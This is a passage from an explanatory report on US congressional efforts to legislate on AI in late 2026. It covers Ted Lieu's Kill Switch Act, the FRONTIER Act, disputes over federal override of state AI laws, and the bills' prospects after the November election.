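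States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

The three areas do not include off switches, so the FRONTIER Act might not override a new California version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, although the state could not require an outside audit to check that the switch worked. The Kill Switch Act would not clearly block such a requirement either, because it has no clause overriding state AI laws.

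The Canary Institute also warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency rules, perhaps for violating free speech, but leave the ban on state rules in place. Developers would then have neither federal nor state transparency duties. The institute suggests adding a sentence that ties the ban to the federal rules.

Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace some state ones, but he opposes barring states from setting stricter rules. In November he asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from each of the 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is writing a separate bill on testing and disclosure and plans to release it before the end of the year. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu wants that bill to work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. HIPAA's privacy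 rules override weaker state rules but let states protect patients more strongly.

Trahan has moved in the same direction. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal rules and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". She had not published a revised bill's text by the end of the month. A floor would make the bill easier for Lieu and other Democrats to support, but would remove much of what the industry and many Republicans hoped to gain from it.

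### The Kill Switch Act's progress

The House sent Lieu's bill to its Homeland Security Committee, whose cybersecurity subcommittee oversees CISA and would be the natural place for a hearing. The bill was still with the committee in late November. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It started with three sponsors from each party, while Lieu's bill started with one from each. Combining the two bills would require several committees to agree.

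#### The September stalemate

In mid-September, several weeks after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, but Congress did not act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police", and President Trump opposed new restrictions. Roll Call reported that none of the safety bills had enough support to move forward, although Lieu was urging colleagues to back his.

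The Senate was no closer to a vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI bill they had not released. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

#### The election and the last weeks

In November Democrats won control of the House, starting in January. On 9 November Lieu said Congress should pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Nine days later House Democrats elected him unopposed as chair of their caucus, the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership.

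Lieu's new job will give him more influence from January, but it will help him little in December. Johnson largely decides which bills reach the House floor until the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. He could bring up a bill that the committee had not approved, but under the usual fast procedure it would need two-thirds of the votes. The Senate would also have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. Lieu could also try to attach the bill to a larger one that Congress must pass by the end of the year. Kennedy, who wants a much weaker kill switch law, said in September that an AI bill would "likely" be impossible in the lame-duck session.

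At an event on 1 December, Lieu told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." He expects a Democratic House to hold more hearings on AI and vote on AI bills. He also said Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, as the Kill Switch Act does, because detailed requirements could go out of date.

If the bill has not become law by 3 January, it will expire with this Congress. Lieu and Moran could introduce it again the same day, but it would get a new number and go back to committee. Democrats would then chair the committees and control the House schedule. A Senate minority could still block it by filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill would probably need support from either Trump or many more Republicans.
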